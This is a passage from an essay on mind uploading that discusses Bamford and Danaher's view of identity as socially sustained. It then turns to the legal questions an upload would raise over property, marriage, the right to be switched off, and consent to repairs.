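Bamford and Danaher distinguish two ways in which society can construct something. People make wristwatches, but a watch would still be a watch if the society that made it collapsed. A prime minister holds that position only as long as people accept the procedure that conferred it. They think a person's public identity, made up of roles, rights and duties, is constructed mostly in the second way, while someone's private sense of who they are is constructed mostly in the first, because other people do much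 to shape it.

Bamford and Danaher argue that a community can sustain one identity across different bodies without any technology. Their main example is the Dalai Lama. The present one was two when Tibetan Buddhists identified him as the reincarnation of his predecessor. The predecessor's disciples then taught him the traditions and memories that went with the role, and he came to see himself as part of the lineage. Bamford and Danaher do not assume that reincarnation occurs.

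Bamford and Danaher also discuss amnesia. When Scott Bolzan lost his memories, the people close to him helped him take up his old identity again. Benjaman Kyle, who also had amnesia but had no one to tell him who he was, had to make a new one. Kyle's case shows the limits of the two authors' argument. In 2015 genealogists used his DNA to discover his real name and family, so there had been a fact about his past that nobody around him knew. Bamford thinks there are only beliefs about who a person is, while Danaher suspects that this misses something important.

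Their argument is convincing about public identity, since a copy that everyone treats as Ruth has her place in the family and perhaps her house. The argument is much less convincing about whether Ruth will feel what happens to the copy, because her sister's belief cannot make her feel it.

Bamford and Danaher name five things that would make a transfer more credible:

- transferring more and better information
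- a body that looks and works like the old one
- no long gap in time
- physical continuity with the old body
- gradual change

A hybrid brain does well on all of these factors. A copy that first runs in a virtual world thirty years after Ruth's death does badly on most, even if its memory is perfect. The factors affect what people will believe, not whether they are right. People could find a well-made robot with no experiences very credible, yet might doubt a conscious copy with halting speech. Their other beliefs matter too. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that beliefs about an afterlife helped to predict who approved of uploading.

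### Property, marriage and the off switch

A court could decide each right separately, without settling whether the copy is Ruth. For property, the timing of the scan may matter more than the copy's identity. If technicians can preserve a brain only after a doctor has declared death, as Nectome plans, Ruth's heirs may own her house decades before her copy runs. She could set up a trust to pay for the copy's upkeep without anyone having to prove that it was her. If engineers made several copies, a court would have to decide how to divide the money. Sandberg notes that votes would raise a similar problem, because someone could make copies to win an election.

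Death also ends a marriage. A widower might welcome his wife's copy, or he might have remarried. Requiring both to consent again would protect them from being bound together if the copy no longer loved him. These problems don't arise with a hybrid brain because the patient never dies, although a spouse may still want a divorce if a device has changed the patient's character.

The most urgent right would be the right to be switched off. Linssen and Koene say that an upload who was suffering could ask the company running it to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which would be like euthanasia. They warn that companies may have different moral views about this and that regulations may restrict it. They also suggest that uploads should own the hardware they run on, as people own their bodies, and that companies should be liable for defects in the upload or for harm from running it at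 too low a fidelity. Ownership would not help an upload that could not ask for anything, so before the scan Ruth would have to give someone the authority to pause the upload. Pausing should normally come before deletion, because a later treatment might help.

Repairing an incomplete upload also raises problems of consent. A Gizmodo article proposes that uploads should have a right not to have their code changed against their will. Ruth's copy without emotion might be indifferent to getting its feelings back, and the copy that cannot form memories might agree to treatment and then forget that it had. A repair that used a bad learning rule could also destroy the memories that copy still has. The engineers might want to try the repair on a duplicate first, but the duplicate would be as conscious as the copy it came from, and a failed repair would leave them with a second damaged copy to care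 for.
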